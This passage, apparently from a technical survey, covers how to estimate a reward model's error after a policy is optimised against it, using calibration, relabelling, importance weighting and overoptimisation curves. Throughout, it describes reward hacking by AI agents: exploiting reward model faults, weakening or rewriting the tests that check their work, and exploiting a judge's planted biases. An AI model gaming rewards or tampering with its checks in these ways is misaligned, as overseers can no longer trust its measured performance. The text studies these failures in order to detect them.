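The mean gap and calibration error for the main reward also show that overrating in some score bands partly cancelled underrating in others. If every band had been underrated, the calibration error would have equalled the mean gap of about 0.05. It was larger, which implies that underrated bands contributed about 0.062 and overrated ones about 0.012. The small amount of overrating hidden in the mean gap is reassuring for this run.

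The result did not carry over to harder prompts. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start. The mean score there was 0.28 and the true accuracy 0.17, so the same reward model's scores, which had been slightly too low, were now too high by 0.11. An audit on ordinary problems would therefore have given the wrong sign for the error on hard ones. The error probably arose because the calibration data had a more even mix of right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the reward.

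The researchers propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. On a separate set of programming answers, 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but the researchers did not test recalibration on the hard problems. Both training runs were short (100 and 50 steps) and each used a single seed, so neither rules out exploitation later in training.

A developer without an answer key could still afford measurements like these. The squared errors reported for the main run imply that 256 labelled responses, the number in one training step, would give the mean gap with a standard error of about 0.017 if the responses were independent. The developer could buy that many labels at each of several checkpoints to see whether the error was growing.

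*Reasoning over mathematical objects* examines whether training the reward model on the policy's own responses helps. The researchers trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter judge, each on responses from a different language model, and used each copy to train the same small policy. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Judge used as the reward | Policy's average score |
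|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2 |
| Judge without extra training | 41.9 |
| Trained on a weaker model's responses | 41.1 |
| Trained on a stronger model's responses | 40.4 |
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4 |

Training on the policy's own responses gave the best result, but much of the advantage comes from one competition. Without that competition, the lead over the untrained judge shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the lead over the other two trained judges shrinks from 2.3–3.0 points to about 1.3. The responses also came from the policy before optimisation, so they could not include faults that appeared only during optimisation. The experiment is modest evidence that a reward model should learn from responses by the policy it will train, but it doesn't measure reward error directly.

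### Relabelling as the policy moves

Many developers repeatedly label responses from the latest policy, retrain the reward model, and optimise a new policy against it. In the running example, 1,000 labels on the optimised policy's responses would include about 400 exploits, and a reward model trained on them should learn to score exploits correctly. But if the reward model has another fault that affects one in a thousand of this policy's responses, the new labels will include only about one example of it. The next policy could then exploit that fault as the previous policy exploited the first, because the reward model's labels always come from earlier policies.

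*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models were even smaller. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but every design still showed some after the fourth. For most methods, the gains faded after three rounds.

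Pooling the labels from every round gave much better policies than using only the latest ones or sampling a fixed number from each round. This makes sense because a reward model trained only on recent responses may lose its corrections for errors that the policy has stopped exploiting. Restarting each round from the original policy also worked reliably, whereas policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the gold reward model made no mistakes by definition, so results with human labels could well be worse.

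More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Most responses came to contain certain patterns that the reward model favoured. Retraining the reward model on these patterns did not stop the policy from exploiting it. The reward model's test accuracy went from 78.48% to 78.61%, but that doesn't show whether retraining fixed the particular faults if the test set contains few examples of them. Adding an explicit penalty for each pattern and updating the penalties during training worked better, but the penalties can only target patterns that have already appeared in the policy's responses.

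Relabelling improves the reward model, but the labels from each round measure its error only on responses from that round's policy. Estimating its error on the final policy's responses requires labelling a fresh sample of them.

### How many labels, and on which responses

The mean reward error in the example is easy to estimate because exploits are common. Fresh labels are much less informative about rare failures. If a developer labels 300 random responses and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. A system that answers a million requests a day could still fail about 10,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 at the same confidence level takes about 300,000 labels with no failures.

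The developer can find more failures by labelling suspicious responses more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer then has to divide each labelled residual by the probability of choosing that response. Landesberg and Narayan's estimator allows for this, and the ordinary version is the special case where every response is equally likely to be chosen.

Suppose one in a thousand responses is a failure, and the developer generates 100,000. A random sample of 300 would contain no failures 74% of the time. Suppose also that a detector flags 1,000 responses, including 80 of the 100 failures. If the developer labels 200 of the flagged responses and 100 of the rest, the flagged sample will contain about 16 failures. That is enough to study them and to estimate that flagged failures make up 0.08% of all output, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points.

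Targeted labelling is good for finding failures that the detector recognises, but it is worse than random sampling at showing that no others exist. The 100 labels on unflagged responses will almost certainly contain no failures, which would still allow a failure rate of up to 3% among those responses. With no failures, the random sample of 300 would have allowed only about 1% overall. If one of the unflagged labels is a failure, it stands for 990 responses and raises the estimated failure rate by a percentage point. This brings back the problem of large weights, but here the developer sets the weights and can limit them by keeping a minimum labelling rate for every response.

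A detector must also do better than chance. The ensemble uncertainty that Gleave and Irving tested did not, although they were trying to improve the reward model rather than estimate its error.

For the number of labels, Landesberg and Narayan derive a square-root rule. Suppose the variance of the estimate is a/n + b/m, a score costs c_s and a label costs c_l. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

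m/n = √[(c_s · b)/(c_l · a)].

In their benchmark, a label cost about 16 times as much as a score and b/a was about 0.45, so the best share of responses to label was 17%. They had labelled 5% in their example setting. If a human label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, the formula would give about 2%. The formula minimises the variance of a mean, so it can't be used to decide how many labels a search for rare failures needs.

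### When the labels are wrong

Every estimate so far treats the labels as the true reward. Random labeling mistakes do little harm because they average out. In the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each label raises the standard error of the average error on 100 fresh responses from 0.042 to 0.046.

Mistakes that the labeller shares with the reward model are much more serious. An exploit might be a confident answer with a subtle error, and the confidence that raised its score may also fool a hurried rater. If raters give half of the exploits the reward model's own score of 0.95, the measured reward error is 0.17 instead of 0.34. If they do so for all exploits, the measured error is zero and the reward model passes every audit. More labels from the same raters would reduce the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

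Landesberg and Narayan's chatbot benchmark has this weakness. Its labels and scores came from two models made by the same company, using identical grading instructions. The audit could detect only faults on which the two models disagreed. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the labels reflect what people would want on careful reflection, and their method does not cover how to choose the labeller. The programming experiment is stronger evidence in this respect because its labels came from running the code and did not depend on any model's judgment. Unit tests can miss bugs too, but they are unlikely to miss them for the same reasons as a judge that only reads the code.

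A developer can check cheap labels against careful ones by applying the same correction a second time. The cheap labels take the place of the predictions, and a random subset also gets careful labels from experts with enough time:

mean error = [average error by cheap labels] + [average of (cheap label − careful label) on the subset].

Correcting the estimate with expert labels removes the bias that less careful labels introduce, but it may save little expert labelling. Suppose hurried raters label 1,000 of the optimised policy's responses and are fooled by half of the exploits, and experts relabel 100 of those responses. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.035, compared with 0.042 using the experts' 100 labels alone. Precision depends mainly on the number of careful labels, and the correction cannot remove mistakes that the experts share with the reward model.

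## What changes when the policy acts over many steps?

An agent that writes software or manages an account takes many actions in one run, and each action affects the situation it faces next. In reinforcement learning, these situations are called states, and the sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The optimised policy acts differently from the reference policy, so it also reaches different states, some of which the reference policy may never have encountered.

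The visited-state distribution describes how often a policy is in each state and what it does there. For runs of T steps it is

d_π(s, a) = (1/T) Σ P(π is in state s at step t and takes action a), summed over the T steps.

If a reward model scores every step, the mean reward error per step is the sum of d_π(s, a) · e(s, a) over all states and actions.

We can extend the running example to an agent that writes code in 50 steps and can weaken the tests that check its work at any step. A run in which it does so counts as an exploit, with a score of 0.95 and a true reward of 0.1. Suppose the reference policy weakens the tests once in 50,000 steps and the optimised policy once in 100. Exploits then make up 0.1% of the reference policy's runs and about 40% of the optimised policy's, as before. The optimised policy also takes 21% of its steps with weakened tests already in place, compared with 0.05%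 for the reference policy. A reviewer who checked the optimised policy's next action in 100 of the reference policy's states would expect to find one that weakens the tests, whereas 100 complete runs of the optimised policy would include about 40 exploits.

### Density ratios multiply along a trajectory

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities of responding as it did. Both policies face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel in the density ratio:

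w(trajectory) = Π π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t), multiplied over all steps.

KL divergences add up over steps as they do over tokens, so fifty steps at 0.2 nats each total 10 nats. That again requires about 22,000 labels, but a person may need much longer to judge a trajectory than a single answer. If each step has its own label, the evaluator can weight that label using only the ratios up to that step. This reduces the variance for early steps, but doesn't help when one label covers the whole run.

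Language-model agents can be much further apart than 10 nats. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on command-line tasks with a limit of 50 turns. By the end of the trained agents' successful runs, the log density ratio had reached about 228 nats. A KL divergence of that size would require about 10⁹⁹ logged runs. Yet the original model assigned the trained agents' individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Part of the gap may come from the reasoning that the agents write before acting, which counts towards the 228 nats but not towards the comparison of actions. The environment responds only to actions, so an evaluator would like to leave the reasoning out of the weights, but that would require summing the probability of each action over all the reasoning that could precede it, which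 would take far too much computation.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested standard estimators on agents that answered questions, ran simulated science experiments, did household tasks or shopped online. In most tests, each estimator ranked five versions of one agent, with random actions replacing between none and all of the agent's own. The absolute values of the log density ratios reached 18 to 35 nats, depending on the task. Plain weighting had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the true ranking, so it usually ranked worse versions higher. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, but a single trajectory often had nearly all the weight, and some of its best results came from ties caused by rounding.

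The probabilities were also approximate. In one household task, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not an available command, and the software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1". The correct probability of going to cabinet 1 is the total probability of every text the software would have converted to that command, and the evaluators could not calculate this total.

An evaluator can avoid the product by judging each turn separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this with 23 sessions and does not claim an unbiased estimate over longer periods. This method measures the new policy's next action in the old policy's states. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a measurement can be misleading. They compared a trained agent with the original on programming tasks. In a mixture of states from both agents, the trained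 agent chose the better next action in only 46.8% of states. After the researchers introduced an error into the code, it did so in 67.3%. Over complete runs, the trained agent solved 59% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48% for the original.

### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Many trajectories can pass through the same state, and the error at a step often depends on the state and action but not on how the policy got there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, therefore weight each logged step by

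[d_π(s)/d_ref(s)] · [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

where d(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s. This weight is the average of the trajectory weights among logged trajectories that pass through that state and action, so the method is a form of weighting on a summary.

An example with states arranged in a circle shows the benefit of using state ratios instead of trajectory ratios. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise 66% of the time and the new one 34%. Over 50 steps, the KL divergence between the policies is about 10.6 nats, and the coverage coefficient for trajectories is about 146 million. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so the state ratio is 1 and no step has a weight above 1.94.

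The evaluator usually has to estimate the state ratio, because the environment's transition probabilities are unknown. The method uses a balance condition: in the long run, the rate at which a policy arrives in a state equals the share of time it spends there. If v(s) is the state ratio, then for every state s′,

average of v(s) · π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) over logged transitions into s′ = v(s′).

The algorithm looks for a v that minimizes the largest imbalance across a chosen set of test functions. With unlimited data, the error in the estimated reward is at most the largest imbalance that remains, provided the set includes the new policy's true value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. The evaluator does not know that function, so they have to choose a set broad enough to contain it.

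The method also assumes that the reference policy visits every state with some probability, and that a state includes everything relevant to what happens next. In a simulated taxi world with 2,000 states, the method was nearly as accurate as running the new policy. It became more accurate as trajectories got longer, while trajectory weighting became less accurate. But the reference policy was at most 50 of 1,000 training iterations behind the new one, so the two probably visited similar states.

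Several later methods fit similar ratios. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses a ratio that gives less weight to later steps, as part of a procedure for improving policies. The DICE (distribution correction estimation) family of methods can use logs pooled from several policies.

It is difficult to choose a state for language-model agents because they usually act on the full record of the run so far. If the evaluator treats that record as the state, only one path leads to each state, and the state ratio is again the product of all the earlier density ratios. A shorter description, such as the current contents of the files, would let different runs share states, but it might omit something that affects the agent's next action. State weighting also cannot supply states that are missing from the log. In the coding example,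 the optimised policy is about 430 times as likely as the logging policy to be working with weakened tests, but a log of 1,000 runs contains only about one run where that happened.

### Estimating values backwards

Fitted value estimation works backward from the last step, without density ratios. The evaluator first fits a model that predicts the last step's reward from the state and action. For each earlier step, the evaluator fits a model that predicts the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, assuming that the new policy chooses the next action. The first step's model gives an estimate for the whole run. The earlier models learn any errors in the later models' predictions.

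*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that this accumulation can make the number of samples any method needs grow exponentially with the number of steps. The result holds even when every policy's values are an exact linear function of d known features and the log covers all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. These conditions make estimation easy for a single step, but over H steps the worst case requires a number of samples proportional to (d/2)^H, which is about ten billion for 20 features and 10 steps.

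The construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that the log never contains. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √(d/2), so by linearity its value is √(d/2) times the value of an ordinary state. One of the two actions in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the value grows by the same factor at each earlier step. The policy starts in the special state. Its total value is 1 if the ordinary states' average reward at the last step is (d/2)^(−H/2), and 0 if that average is 0. Because individual rewards at that step are either 1 or −1, telling the two averages apart takes about (d/2)^H labels.

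Real environments may well be easier than this one. Wang, Foster and Kakade give two conditions under which fitted estimation works. The first is that the shift is small at every step. But their error bound multiplies the shifts together, and a factor of 1.2 at each of 50 steps comes to about 9,100. The second is that working back one step from any linear function of the features gives another linear function. This is a much stronger requirement than linear values, and an evaluator with only a log would struggle to check it.

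### Tests with human feedback

People often rate a whole session rather than each step. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides each final rating among the steps so that the parts add up to the rating and similar steps receive similar amounts. Existing estimators can then use these amounts as estimated rewards for each step.

They tested the method on four Parkinson's patients with brain stimulators, 1,288 students using tutoring software, and a simulated task of answering questions about images. Each patient tried six policies that adjusted the stimulation every two seconds for over ten minutes. The outcome combined the patient's satisfaction, hand speed and tremor. Dividing each rating among the steps, rather than assigning all of it to the last step, reduced errors and improved rankings for all four types of estimator.

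For the students, the outcome was the improvement between two exams. The researchers used four years of data to predict the results of four tutoring policies in a fifth year. In the table, regret is how much worse the policy ranked first performed than the best policy.

| Estimator | Rank correlation, rating on last step | Rank correlation, rating divided | Regret, rating on last step | Regret, rating divided |
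|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weighting | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| State ratios (DICE) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Fitted values | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The rankings improved, but the choice of policy mostly did not. Only DICE had lower regret, and the difference was well within its margin of error. The patients' results were also a fairly easy test, because clinicians had screened out risky policies and some of the remaining ones performed similarly.

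The patient data also show that a training reward can be a poor measure of what people experience. The rank correlation between the training reward and the human outcome ranged from −0.6 to 0.09 across the four patients. The ordinary correlations were all negative, which Gao, Gao and colleagues attribute to the training reward consisting of penalties while the human scores were positive. That can't be the explanation, because moving a scale's zero point doesn't change a correlation. With only six policies per patient, chance could account for much of the poor correlation.

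### Limiting the change in visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers should limit how much training changes the states a policy visits, and not just its actions. Let ρ be the correlation between score and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visited-state distributions. They prove that

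gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in score / σ_score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. In the original one-step example, ρ is 0.92 and the bound allows the mean true reward to fall by up to 0.118, which is close to the actual fall of 0.115. But a log without exploits would give ρ = 1, and the bound would then promise a gain of about 0.225.

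They also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can give such a guarantee over many steps. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the score penalises the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in four simulated environments (higher is better, and the scales differ). Both limits use the chi-squared divergence.

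| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting which states the policy visits made a large difference for glucose but only a small one for traffic. The results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. The developer also has to run the new policy during training, because the penalty comes from a neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's states from the reference policy's. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of limit are the same.

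### Simulators have errors of their own

A developer who cannot yet run the policy in its real setting may be able to run it in a simulator and label the states it reaches there. This avoids relying on an old log that overlaps poorly with the states the policy visits, but the estimate then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator gets the environment's response wrong at 1% of steps, about 40% of 50-step runs will contain at least one mistake.

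Training a policy in the simulator may also steer it toward those mistakes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to repeat. They set up a game in which one player looks for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that difference. Finding that policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward.

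In control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible performance in the real environment. But the method relies on real data from the places where the simulator fails, so it is least useful when the developer can't collect that data.

*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the predicted reward whenever a simulated run enters states that are improbable under the logged data. The paper's guarantee weakens in proportion to the reward model's largest error on any state and action. An evaluator would need to know this largest error in advance, and it is harder to establish than the average error.

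The simulator that Liu, Xiong and colleagues built for language-model agents learns from logs alone. Its average rank correlation was 0.82, much higher than that of any standard estimator they tested. But ranking an agent above more random versions of itself is fairly easy, and a correct ranking doesn't show how large any error is. The simulator also learns its rewards from the log and tends to generate familiar observations. If the log contained only one run in which the agent weakened the tests, the simulator would have little basis for predicting the value of such runs.

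Test environments that run real software can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues studied a trained programming agent that beat the original by 11 percentage points when given the full number of turns, but did 5 points worse than the original when given a quarter as many. A developer who tested the agent with a high turn limit would expect an improvement that users with a low limit would not get.

### Staged release and users who respond

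In a staged release, the developer gives the new policy to a small share of users, labels a sample of their sessions, and widens access if the errors are acceptable. The labels come from states the policy actually visits, and an undiscovered exploit can harm only a limited number of people.

Early sessions can still miss states that matter later. A four-week trial cannot include an account that the agent has managed for a year, and early users may be more expert than later ones. The number of users can also change the environment. Suppose an agent books medical appointments by reserving several slots and cancelling the extras. Few others will notice if 1% of patients use it, but if 60% do, free slots become scarce and the agent faces states that no early session contained.

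People may also treat the new system differently, such as by checking its work less often as they come to trust it. The formula for trajectory weights assumes that the environment responds to the same history with the same probabilities under both policies. If users respond differently, the correct weight must also be multiplied at each step by the probability of the user's response now, divided by its probability when the log was collected. The developer knows neither probability. A shift of 0.05 nats per step would add 2.5 nats over 50 steps, more than the whole KL divergence in the original example. Fresh labels reflect changes that have already happened, but they cannot measure how users will behave after another year of relying on the system.

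## What changes because the policy was trained against the reward model?

The theory behind importance weighting assumes that the new policy was fixed before the log was drawn. An optimised policy breaks this assumption because it was trained against a reward model that was trained on the labels. The policy therefore depends on the labels, including any chance gaps in them.

In the running example, suppose the developer trains the reward model on the log of 1,000 responses, and a single labelled exploit is enough to make it score exploits low. Then only the 37% of logs without exploits can lead to the optimised policy. Reweighting any of these logs gives an estimated reward error of zero, when the true value is 0.34. The estimator is still unbiased for a policy fixed in advance, but the logs that would have given higher estimates never produce this policy. Estimates from a second log, not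 used in training, would average 0.34, although 37% of such logs would also contain no exploits.

### How selection turns noise into overrating

Selection also affects small, common errors. Suppose the reward model overrates half of all ordinary responses by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1, so its mean error on them is zero. If a developer draws two ordinary responses and keeps the one with the higher score, the winner is overrated unless both draws were underrated, and the mean error is 0.05. With four draws it is 0.0875. Training with a KL penalty at τ = 0.1 makes overrated responses e² (about 7.4) times as common as underrated ones, for a mean error of 0.076. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

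When true quality varies too, selection picks up both quality and error. Gao and colleagues model the score as the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For each unit that the score rises, the expected true reward rises by

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of any gain in score is then error, so best-of-16 sampling would raise the mean score by about 0.25 but the true reward by only about 0.125. Under these assumptions more optimisation never lowers the true reward, so this kind of noise can't explain the experiments where it fell. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy is optimised for higher scores, as happens when it finds exploits in the reward model.

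In principle a reward model can avoid the winner's curse. If every score equals the response's expected true reward given the labels, then any policy chosen using those labels has an expected reward error of zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this fact in one of its proofs. Such a reward model would pull extreme scores towards the average by exactly the right amount, which requires correct assumptions about rewards before training on any labels. A reward model that gives exploits a score of 0.95 clearly doesn't have those assumptions.

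### What separate labels fix

Residuals on the training labels may not show the winner's curse at all. Suppose 100 responses are each worth 0.5, and each has one label with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. A reward model flexible enough to reproduce every label will give its highest-scoring response about 0.75. That score is about 0.25 too high, but its residual is zero because it matches the label. New labels for the same response would average 0.5, which would reveal the error.

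Averaging several labels reduces the problem. If the reward model scores each kind of response by the mean of its m labels, and the label noise has variance σ², then

mean squared residual on training labels = σ²(1 − 1/m),

mean squared residual on new labels = σ²(1 + 1/m).

With two labels per kind, the second figure is three times the first.

Separate labels work because their noise is independent of the noise the reward model learned. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. A check like this catches errors caused by noise in one set of labels. It would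 probably miss exploits, because both halves came from the same kinds of response and the same raters.

Separate labels also stop being independent once the developer uses them to choose a policy. Suppose 20 checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in training) are equally good, and the developer estimates the true reward of each from 100 fresh labels, with a standard error of 0.027. The checkpoint with the highest estimate will appear about 0.05 better than it is, on average. To get an unbiased estimate for that checkpoint, the developer needs another fresh sample of labels.

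### One policy or every policy

A guarantee can allow for this kind of choice if it covers every policy the developer might have picked. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. Suppose an estimate is the average of n independent terms, each within a range of width 1. For one policy fixed in advance, the estimate is within

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For K policies at once, the evaluator allows each a failure probability of δ/K, and the margin becomes

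√[ln(2K/δ) / (2n)].

With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 for one policy, 0.073 for a thousand and 0.094 for a million. If the estimates use density ratios up to W, the terms can span a range W times as wide, and the margin grows by the same factor.

The margin grows slowly with the number of policies, but a language model can represent an enormous number of them. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and keeping the margin at 0.05 for all of them would take about two trillion labels. That estimate is far too pessimistic, since training can reach only some of these settings and many of them behave alike, but nobody knows how to count the policies that training could produce.

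A guarantee that covers every possible policy is a guarantee about the single worst response, because some policy always gives that response. In the running example, the limit is 0.85. Dann and colleagues, who hold simulators to a similar standard, note that if a simulator gives every deterministic policy its exact real value, it also does so for every randomised policy, so randomising adds no new way to exploit the simulator.

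The KL bound described earlier is a compromise between these extremes. It holds for every policy within a given distance of the reference policy, so it still applies to one trained against the reward model, provided the evaluator knows the errors on reference responses. If those errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the bound simplifies to σ√(2·KL). With σ = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 2.33 nats, the bound is 0.22. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root form to work by Russo and Zou on selection bias in data analysis.

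### From one checkpoint to the next

An estimate that is valid for one checkpoint can be badly out of date by the next. The table shows the running example as the KL penalty is relaxed, with τ falling from 0.2 in the second row to 0.033 in the last. Each row uses the exact solution of the penalised objective.

| KL divergence (nats) | Exploits | Mean score | Mean true reward | Mean reward error |
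|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.001 |
| 0.13 | 0.8% | 0.560 | 0.554 | 0.007 |
| 0.96 | 4.4% | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.037 |
| 2.29 | 14% | 0.775 | 0.660 | 0.115 |
| 3.26 | 28% | 0.832 | 0.596 | 0.236 |
| 4.05 | 46% | 0.867 | 0.478 | 0.388 |
| 4.85 | 64% | 0.896 | 0.350 | 0.546 |

At 0.13 nats, a sample of 100 fresh responses has a 45% chance of containing no exploits. At 0.96 nats, it contains about four, which is enough to estimate the error at that point, but the error in the last row is 15 times as large.

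Extrapolating from early checkpoints can overestimate the true reward at later ones. A curve of the form α√KL + β·KL that passes exactly through the first three true rewards predicts 0.82 at 4.85 nats, but the actual value is 0.35. Even a policy that gave only strong responses would earn less than 0.82. Early rewards mostly reflect strong responses replacing ordinary ones. The later decline comes from exploits, which were too rare at the early checkpoints to affect the fit.

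*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are wrong in different parts of the score range. When the errors are among the highest scores, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows.

### Gao's curves and later tests

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that simple curves could describe overoptimisation in real language models. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against them. Writing d for √KL, they fitted the gain in gold reward as

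best-of-N: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so a developer who knew both coefficients would know when to stop optimizing. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to about 6 nats, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves for the true reward but could not find a satisfactory one for the reward model's own score, and their extrapolated fits underestimated that score at large KL divergences. Forecasting the reward model's error requires both. A developer can measure the score once the new policy exists, but by then could also label the policy's responses. The curves also don't transfer between optimization methods, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the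 same gain. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down if models became capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

The square root has a simple explanation. If a policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(t · score) and t is small, the true reward rises by about t · Cov(true reward, score) and the KL divergence is about t²σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the score. Eliminating t gives

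gain ≈ √2 · [Cov(true reward, score)/σ] · √KL.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive this term and the next one, which is proportional to KL itself. They estimate both coefficients from repeated human ratings before any optimisation. On summaries, translations and stories, the two-term forecast was more accurate than the square-root term alone. In the running example, it predicts a gain of 0.035 at 0.1 nats, and the actual gain is 0.033. They checked the forecast only up to 0.1 nats and make none beyond that. When they trained a language model with DPO, the gain was about half what the theory gives for an ideal policy at the same distance.

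*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the general shape of the curves. It found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits GPT-4's ratings of policies trained without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the curve was fitted to existing results.

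Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. They prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

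The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no reason to prefer any others. The experiment measured the peak gain from best-of-N as M increased from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a line in log M 99.0%, and a line in M only 57%. The first two fits are too close to separate for that model, but √(log M) fit clearly better for the two larger ones. Either way, returns diminish quickly, since √(log M) grows by only 40% over this range. The experiment included neither human labels nor policy training, and the theory assumes independent rewards, which rules out a fault shared by many responses.

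Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the benefit of relabelling. If the coefficients stay constant and a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds, the final gain increases by βd · log k, so each extra round adds less than the one before. That fits the shrinking gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, although each of their rounds was a full training run.

### When an exploit takes off

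Smooth curves are least useful when the policy discovers a new exploit partway through training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a language model judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They tested four biases on each of two datasets. None of the eight runs showed hacking in the first 60 steps. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six runs and never began in the other two. In five of those six, use of the exploit then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. At step 60, the true reward would have given a developer no basis for predicting the hacking.

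This abruptness is partly a result of how percentages change when odds grow steadily. If training multiplies the odds of an exploit by a constant factor at each step, going from 0.1% to 1% of responses takes as long as going from 9% to 50%. The first change is hard to detect in a sample of 100 labels, while the second looks like a sudden collapse. Developers who know what the exploit looks like could catch the early growth by automatically searching thousands of responses for it.

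The rate of hacking before reinforcement learning is, alone, a poor predictor of the rate afterward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that language models started with almost no hacking, yet some of those given extra training on examples beforehand reached rates of 80% to 90% within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without the extra training, only two of eight models learned to hack. Hacking may also decline during training and then return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that tried to rewrite their tests and failed, went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully. Extrapolating from the middle phase would wrongly predict a continued decline in hacking.

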